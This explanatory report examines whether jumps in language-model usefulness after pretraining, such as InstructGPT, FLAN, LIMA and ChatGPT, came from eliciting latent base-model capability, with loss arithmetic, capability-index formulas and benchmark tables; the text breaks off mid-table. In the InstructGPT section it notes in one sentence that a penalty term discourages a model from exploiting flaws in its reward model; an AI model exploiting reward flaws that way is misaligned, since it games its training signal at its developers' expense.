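# Jumps in AI Usefulness After Pretraining: Discontinuities or Delayed Use of Latent Capability?

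## Base models, post-training and measures of capability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. A model that has only gone through pretraining is a base model. All later training is called post-training, a term that began inside OpenAI and reached the public with GPT-4 in 2023 (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

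Several of the largest gains in what these models can usefully do came after pretraining, at times when pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in pretraining) had hardly changed. In March 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a group of models further trained to follow written requests. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 base. In September 2024 it announced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that on three of its four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before.

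Pretraining changed much less over those years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, in OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is indirect evidence about compute, because OpenAI's chart shows how well each base model predicts text and does not report FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in post-training and that a bigger base model was still on its way, as quoted in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

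### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The weights start at random values. At every position in a passage, the network gives a probability to each token that might come next. The training program computes how improbable the network had made the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Large models repeat this for trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts, the layout of a contract and the usual order of steps in a proof all help with prediction, so training pushes the weights towards encoding all of them.

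The quantity that training reduces is the pretraining loss. It is the average, over all $T$ tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | −ln(probability) |
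|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| fell | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| all | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| night | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 8.29, and dividing by four gives the loss on this sentence, 2.07. A model that gave "all" a probability of 0.20 and matched the first model everywhere else would have a loss of 1.90, which is better because it is lower. Many people report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity (hence "log-perplexity" for the loss itself). Here the perplexity is about 8, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

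With base-2 logarithms, the same sum gives a number of bits, 12 for the whole sentence. Greene points out that a standard coding method can store a long text in almost exactly the number of bits this sum gives, as long as the reader has the same model. That is why people in the field describe pretraining as learning to compress.

Developers measure a base model's loss on text it did not see in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation group METR report that this loss improved by only about 0.022 a year in OpenAI's base models from 2022 to early 2026, before the pace rose about sevenfold. Loss depends on the choice of text and how it is split into tokens, so Mowshowitz warns against comparing different model families. It also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science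 officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss can also fail to reflect ability at all. As an extreme example, Ivanov notes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity (the exponential of loss) and could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Why a base model does not answer

Nothing in pretraining specifically rewards a model for answering a user's question. If a user types "What is the boiling point of water on the summit of Everest?" into a base model, a likely continuation is another question, perhaps "Why does pasta take longer to cook at high altitude?", because such questions often appear in worksheets on the web. A University of New Mexico teaching page likewise describes a base model that continues a list of quiz questions by adding more.

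The model may well be able to answer, though. If the user writes "Q:" before the question and ends the prompt with "A:", the most probable continuation is a temperature, somewhere near 70 °C. *Moving Toward Chat*, a chapter from an O'Reilly programming book, presents this as a general way to "trick" a base model into doing many tasks besides completing documents.

Elicitation means getting a model to show ability it already has, by prompting, tools, sampling or light training. Latent capability is ability that a base model has but does not show in ordinary use. The term means little without a stated method of elicitation, since a stronger method may bring out more. Usable capability is what a model does reliably for a user at ordinary cost and effort. The base model above has latent knowledge of the boiling point of water on Everest, and adding "Q:" and "A:" to the prompt makes that knowledge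 usable, at least for people who know to do so.

### The stages after pretraining

Lambert defines post-training as the techniques that make base models more useful for later tasks, and names three ways of optimising the weights, in the order they entered common use.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on requests paired with good answers. It updates the weights with the same next-token procedure as pretraining, which makes the words of a good answer more probable after a request.

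Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each task many times, and the updates raise the probability of the token sequences that ended in a correct answer. These sequences include the chain of thought, which is the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. RLVR is the main way developers turn a model into a reasoning model, which writes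 a long chain of thought before each reply.

In practice, developers combine these methods. For InstructGPT, they tuned the model on instructions, trained a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed the training of its main model, R1, whose training alternated between learning from examples and reinforcement learning. By 2026, Lambert says, some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

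Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute is divided. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. A falling share does not show that pretraining compute itself shrank. Given this shift, though, an argument about what post-training did for ChatGPT may not apply to a model from 2026.

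### Changes that leave the weights alone

A finished model can become more useful while its weights stay fixed. Developers and users can change:

- the prompt, for example by including a few solved problems or asking for step-by-step working;
- the tools, through a program around the model (a harness) that runs searches, calculations or code on its behalf and returns the results as text;
- the sampling, since a model only supplies probabilities and a separate procedure picks tokens from them, so a user can draw twenty answers and keep the most common one, or the one that passes a test;
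- the test-time compute, which is the compute spent when a trained model answers. Longer chains of thought use more of it, and so do extra samples.

In practice these changes are hard to separate from training. Lambert shows OpenAI's results for o1 on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, where accuracy rises with the compute used in training and with the compute used to answer. Epoch AI says of its own data that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and the growth of compute for answering all arrived within the same few months. That makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the jump.

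### One number for capability

Calling a jump large requires a scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and any single benchmark is informative only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near the maximum. A capability index joins many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where different students may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

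$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. For a model at 140, $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ on WeirdML is 0.08 × (140 − 145.4) = −0.43, which gives an expected score of 39%. The same model should get 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

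Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties by finding the values that best fit the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model does. Claude models, for instance, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

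The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, whether from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch AI assumed rather than discovered. On a benchmark with slope 1, the curve converts a rise from 27% to 50% into one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% into two, but no observation shows that the second rise is twice the gain in ability. Ho and colleagues also tried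 a straight line with cut-off ends, which fitted the scores about equally well. A different curve would keep the models in roughly the same order but change the distances between them.

The essay treats the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem and the benchmarks as a larger one, because designers build benchmarks to test the models of the day. From 2024, a wave of new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. By the essay's rough calculation, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the change of tests. The essay calls the evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is consistent with this account, but Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that WeirdML allows five attempts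 and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The apparent size of a capability gain depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many users had felt that the later step was the smaller one. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. Steady progress on the index therefore corresponds to exponential progress on the time horizon.

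The index also has little data from the period when two of the jumps happened. It starts in 2023, and Epoch AI had to add a GPT-3.5 result to extend its study of acceleration back to March 2022. Even with more data, a benchmark average would miss much of what changed when ordinary people could type a request and get an answer.

### Three readings of the jumps

One reading is that the jumps were discontinuities, meaning gains far above the earlier trend and equal to many years of progress at the old rate. This claim is only about the size and timing of the gains, so it is compatible with any account of where the ability came from.

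Another view is that the jumps were the delayed use of latent capability. Lambert defends this view in his newsletter, Interconnects, and compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps its chassis and engine and gains speed by improving everything else. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing later methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Raschka (2026) also argues along these lines in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, saying that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

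The remaining view is that post-training creates new capability. Its supporters point to very large fine-tuning sets such as OpenMathInstruct 2, where mathematics scores kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples. Interconnects replies that most of that gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems produces a much larger gain, which suggests that the skill was already there. But in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at each problem, so a few thousand problems can generate a very large amount of training material, which weakens this argument. Interconnects also grants that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

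The last two readings predict different results. If the ability was latent, modest elicitation from an old base model should recover most of the gain, whereas no practical amount of prompting or sampling should do so if post-training created the ability. Trends in finished models cannot settle this, because both readings predict that scores will rise over time even when the loss of the base model is held constant. Ivanov estimates this rise at 6.9 ECI points a year, from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights.

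## Instruction tuning

Among the gains made after pretraining, those from instruction tuning are the strongest candidates for delayed use of latent capability. If that is right, a good prompt should get most of the same improvement from the base model, and the tuned model should still do poorly on tasks where the base model does poorly with every prompt. Experiments from 2021 to 2023 can be used to test both predictions because they compare the same models, now long obsolete, before and after tuning.

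### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement

OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, which it had pretrained in several sizes, including 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human data for the training. The contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves because customers of plain GPT-3 rarely phrased their input as a request.

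The contractors first wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations with the usual next-token prediction. After one pass through the data, the model began to overfit, and its loss on held-out demonstrations rose. But raters preferred the answers it gave after more passes, so the team made 16 passes in total.

Next came the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one sitting produces many comparisons. A separate network with 6 billion parameters learned to give each answer a score $r$, using this loss, averaged over the pairs:

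$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The gap between two scores is the network's estimate of the log odds that a person would choose the first answer over the second. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the network predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the first answer, and the loss is 0.31 if the contractor chose it. If the contractor chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

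For the reinforcement learning, the tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human answers or rankings attached. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to raise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model now gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this step. The subtracted term grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which discourages it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. In the final version OpenAI also mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, to repair benchmark scores that reinforcement learning had damaged.

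Instruction tuning took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% as much), and the reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). The architecture and the pretraining run stayed the same.

### A small tuned model against a large base model

Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

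It would be a mistake to conclude that tuning made the small model as capable as the large one. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and about 57% of such prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where following the request counts for a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on standard benchmarks, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
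|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation, % correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage, F1 score) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

On all four, the small tuned model scores close to the small base model and far below the large one, so these scores depended much more on size than on tuning. The raters' preference therefore measures usable capability, while the table is closer to a measure of what the models could do with help.

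One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story requests in French. InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96% of its tuning data was English. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could also do such tasks but needed more careful prompting.

### Kinds of task that the model had never practised

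OpenAI tested InstructGPT on the same sort of prompts it had used for tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) reports a harder test of FLAN, Google's tuned version of a 137-billion-parameter base model called LaMDA-PT. The researchers sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test each cluster, they tuned a model only on the others, so every score comes from a model that had no instruction tuning on that type of task. Tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

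Without any worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The comparison with its own base model is more informative, because Wei and colleagues also tested LaMDA-PT with up to ten examples in the prompt:

| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, a few examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge, %) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
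| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews, %) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| MRPC (is this a paraphrase?, %) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews, %) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 (does one sentence follow from another?, %) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

In the first three rows, a few examples in the prompt helped the base model as much as tuning did. The base model already had French and general knowledge, though a user who saw only the first and last columns would think that tuning had taught it both. In the fourth row, the examples helped more than tuning. The last three rows fit the latent-capability explanation less well, since tuning beat the examples by 5 to 11 points. A few examples may be a weak way to elicit these skills, or tuning on related tasks may have taught the model something.

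Much of the improvement came from the instructions. When Wei and colleagues tuned on the same data without them, average performance on four unseen task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Tuning on more task clusters also helped, and performance was still improving at seven.

T0, from a large open collaboration, was much smaller, with 11 billion parameters. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) held out four types of task from tuning: inference between sentences, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing a sentence, and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 did better than its untuned base on every held-out dataset, and it matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11. Based on the reported hardware hours, the final tuning run used roughly 2.6% as much computing time as pretraining.

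Sanh and colleagues also tested how much the wording of a prompt matters. They gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for one inference task where guessing scores 50%. One prompt, taken from GPT-3's developers, scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%. A user who does not know which wording to choose gets little benefit from an ability that appears under only one in ten. T0's scores varied less with wording as Sanh and colleagues added more prompts to its training.

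### A thousand examples, or three

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment (training a model to behave as its users want) only teaches it which formats to answer in. If this is right, very little tuning should be enough.

To test whether models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from question-and-answer sites and forums such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They used no reinforcement learning.

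On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. GPT-4 and DaVinci003 had different base models from LIMA, so these results mix the effects of tuning and pretraining. The cleanest comparison is with a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues tuned from the same LLaMa base on 52,000 examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA. In tests on a smaller LLaMa, improving the quality and variety of the training data helped, but adding more of the same kind did little.

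LIMA could hold a coherent conversation even though its training set contained none, and adding 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved this ability. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of its answers by hand and found that six did not do what the prompt asked. They also found that perplexity on held-out answers did not track the quality of LIMA's writing, so they chose the final version by hand. OpenAI saw a similar mismatch with its demonstrations.

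*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) describes URIAL, a fixed prompt with a system instruction and as few as three example exchanges in the style of a helpful assistant. It requires no training. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b scored higher on alignment than the same models after instruction tuning, or after tuning followed by RLHF. On the qualities scored, the useful behaviour was already latent in these base models, and a page or so of text was enough to bring it out.

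In an earlier OpenAI study, prompting recovered less of the gain. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Raters still preferred InstructGPT over the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85% without the prompt. On the log-odds scale that the reward model uses, this is a drop from 1.73 to 0.90, so the prompt closed about half of the gap. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different base models and ways of judging. They show that the share of a gain that counts as latent depends on the base model and the quality of the prompt.

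### What is left for tuning to explain

Convenience and reliability account for much of the rest. Someone has to find a good prompt for the base model, and it takes up room in every request, whereas a tuned model follows a plain request by default. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring this by the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a model, where a "program" might be a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights. After pretraining, strong performance is possible but often requires a program of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cuts that length by orders of magnitude. On this account, the base model already has the ability, and tuning allows a much shorter program to bring it out.

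A definition based on program length also shows how loosely the word "latent" can be used. If eliciting a skill takes gigabytes of instructions, it is hard to say the model had the skill all along, since the instructions could contain much of it.

Wei and colleagues also compared FLAN with its base model using a harder test than a few written examples. They kept both models' weights fixed and used labelled data to optimise a ten-token string of numbers placed in front of each input, a far more thorough search than a person could do by writing prompts. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the base model reached 54.9% with a full training set, barely better than guessing, while FLAN reached 74.0%. On a pronoun task the scores were 72.7% and 86.5%. On question answering from passages, the gap shrank from 22 points with 32 training examples to 3.5 with the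 full set, so more elicitation eventually recovered most of that gain. It did not do so for word meaning, even though FLAN's instruction tuning had not included that type of task. This is some of the best evidence from the period that instruction tuning did more than improve the prompt, though a stronger method might still have found the ability in the base model.

Prompting GPT-3 also did not match instruction tuning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers about 25% of the time under the best of three prompts, while InstructGPT did so 69% of the time. Telling GPT-3 to decline unless certain made it more truthful but did not raise the share of answers that were both true and informative. On customer tasks where the answer should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21%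 against 41%).

Later work on the hypothesis reaches a similar conclusion. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates the superficial part of what a model gains in alignment from the rest. The superficial part was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it fell short of the fully tuned model on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA. According to the paper, earlier experiments showed only that superficial methods work to some degree and did not measure how much of alignment they cover.

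### Where tuning lowered scores or did not help

Tuning also lowered some benchmark scores. OpenAI's reinforcement learning initially cut the largest model's SQuADv2 score from 69.8 to 52.0 and its French-to-English score from 39.9 to 26.6, even with examples in the prompt. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of this loss, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Without examples, the final InstructGPT still scored 15.2 on DROP against 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, the scores were 33.3 and 35.3, so most of that loss was in how the model responded to questions without examples.

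On HellaSwag, T0 scored 33.7% when the prompt included an instruction, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction and left only the text to complete, its score rose to 57.9%. The tuned model had kept an ability that the prompt with the instruction failed to elicit. A low score can therefore be an elicitation failure after tuning as well as before it.

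Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. These tasks already resemble pretraining, so instructions add almost nothing. On ReCoRD, one of the seven, FLAN scored 67.8%, while the base model scored 87.6% when given a single example.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Alternatively, the small models may have had less latent ability for tuning to bring out. Neither explanation can be complete, because Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters. They note that they pretrained on a different objective (filling in missing words) and used more varied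 prompts.

In a small experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) also found that larger models were much better at using written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time at 175 billion parameters and 8.7% at about 6.7 billion. The InstructGPT versions succeeded 35.6% and 5.4% of the time, so instruction tuning did not give the smaller models a skill they lacked.

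Multi-step reasoning was another limit. The blog post *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023) notes that an early instruction-tuned GPT-3 was still poor at step-by-step reasoning, sometimes worse than a smaller model trained on code. It tentatively attributes the skill to code in the training data, while acknowledging that there was no hard evidence for this. It also argues that instruction tuning "unlocks" abilities and cannot inject them, mainly because it uses so little data and compute. InstructGPT used about 77,000 prompts, and Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning used 0.4% of its pretraining compute. This argument is weaker than the experiments with prompts, because a small amount of training can still teach a small skill, and the amount of training does not show what the model could do beforehand.

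### Open recipes since 2024

Developers have used far more than the thousand good examples that the superficial alignment hypothesis might suggest are enough. The recipe for Olmo 3, a fully open model family from late 2025, uses 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe. The instruction-tuning set is about 2,100 times the size of LIMA's. At least 270,000 of its examples are mathematics problems, and about 137,000 train the model to follow precise instructions.

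Developers now want more than good style. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, was developed because earlier open recipes produced models that did well in chat evaluations but lagged on mathematics and on instructions with exact constraints. *Tulu 3* attributes its results largely to careful choice of data and extensive experimentation. Lambert writes in Interconnects that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. He gives one million prompts as a rough industry norm for instruction tuning. Lambert calls LIMA's "superficial alignment hypothesis" another name for his elicitation view, but he rejects the word "superficial".

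OLMoE Instruct's rise from 35 to 48 gives an idea of how much a better post-training recipe can add on the same base model. Both versions had post-training, so the 13 points don't include the first recipe's gain over the base model. A developer who stopped at the first version would have underestimated what the base could support.

Open models also let outsiders study each training stage separately. The developers of OLMo 2 7B released the base model and the versions that followed instruction tuning, training on preference pairs, and a final stage of RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these versions, along with similar sets for other models, and concludes that post-training changes how language models read out what they represent. This is close to the latent-capability view, but it concerns the network's internal workings.

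*Olmo 3* (2025) post-trains one 7-billion-parameter base model in three ways. Two begin with instruction tuning, one for explicit reasoning and the other for conversation. The third, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model without instruction tuning. Because all three start from the same base, researchers can compare them to separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

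## The ChatGPT launch

For most of 2022 OpenAI sold instruction-tuned models to developers, and few people outside the software industry had heard of them. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released a closely related model, ChatGPT, on a free web page. It had more than a million users within five days, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*.

Many people took the launch of ChatGPT as a sudden advance in AI. Whether it was one depends on whether they meant capability (what a skilled user can elicit), usable capability (what an ordinary user gets), or uptake (how many people use the model). Benchmarks with worked examples in the prompt come close to measuring capability, benchmarks with plain questions come closer to measuring usable capability, and user counts measure only uptake. Uptake jumped at the launch. Finding out whether capability or usable capability also jumped requires comparing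 ChatGPT with the models OpenAI was already selling.

### The models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, a service that lets a developer's program send text to a model and receive text back. Apart from ChatGPT, the model names below are the ones used in the API.

| Model | Available from | How OpenAI made it | New pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | Pretraining on 300 billion tokens | Yes |
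| text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT) | January 2022 | Instruction tuning of GPT-3 | No |
| code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5 base model) | First half of 2022 | Pretraining on text and code up to 2021 | Yes |
| text-davinci-002 | First half of 2022 | Instruction tuning of code-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning | No |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF on the same base | No |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | RLHF on the same base, with conversations added to the data | No |

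OpenAI said little about code-davinci-002 beyond the mix of text and code in its training data, so the evidence for a new pretraining run is indirect. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* notes that GPT-3's web text stops in 2019, while the training data of code-davinci-002 runs to 2021. The newer model could also process about 8,000 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3, whose design makes that limit hard to raise after pretraining.

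OpenAI first used the name GPT-3.5 publicly when it published an index of its models. Until then, customers had no way of knowing that text-davinci-002 was no longer based on GPT-3.

Anyone who compares GPT-3 with ChatGPT therefore credits the chatbot with the gains from a newer base model. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (Gilson, Safranek and colleagues, 2023) tested the ChatGPT website, as it stood on 15 December 2022, and two API models on the same 389 multiple-choice medical exam questions. GPT-3 got 78 right, which is about what guessing would achieve, text-davinci-003 got 170 and ChatGPT got 201. On this test, three quarters of the apparent gain from GPT-3 to ChatGPT was already present in text-davinci-003. The fair comparison is between ChatGPT and the GPT-3.5 models in the API, especially text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released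 in the same month as ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI changed, and what its staff said about it

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. For the reward model, trainers ranked alternative versions of the chatbot's messages from conversations. The announcement gives no figures for the amount of data or compute. The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, so the pretraining run was already fixed.

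Three months after ChatGPT's launch, four people who worked on it discussed it in an interview with MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). OpenAI scientist Liam Fedus said his team had fine-tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT, using similar methods and some added conversational data, so "we didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the two models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

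OpenAI used the name "InstructGPT" both for the models in its 2022 paper, which were tuned from GPT-3, and for later tuned versions of GPT-3.5. Fedus's remark makes sense only for the GPT-3.5 versions. Gilson and colleagues also use the name for a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the venture capital firm a16z much the same account. She called the API models and ChatGPT fundamentally the same technology, "maybe with a small difference" from human feedback. But text-davinci-003 also had RLHF, so the remaining difference between it and ChatGPT is the conversational data, which Fedus said turned out to have a big positive effect.

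These people had seen the training runs, and a company rarely has a commercial reason to play down its own product, so their statements deserve considerable weight. But Schulman was talking about standard benchmarks, which seldom involve conversation.

### Benchmark scores before and after

The builders' claim about benchmarks is fairly well supported. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) compared models on tests of multi-step reasoning. Most prompts included worked examples, because plain questions may underestimate a base model. The ChatGPT column shows gpt-3.5-turbo, the version OpenAI added to the API in March 2023. All scores are percentages, and a dash marks a missing score.

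| Benchmark | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.6 | 55.4 | – | 74.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 64.5 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
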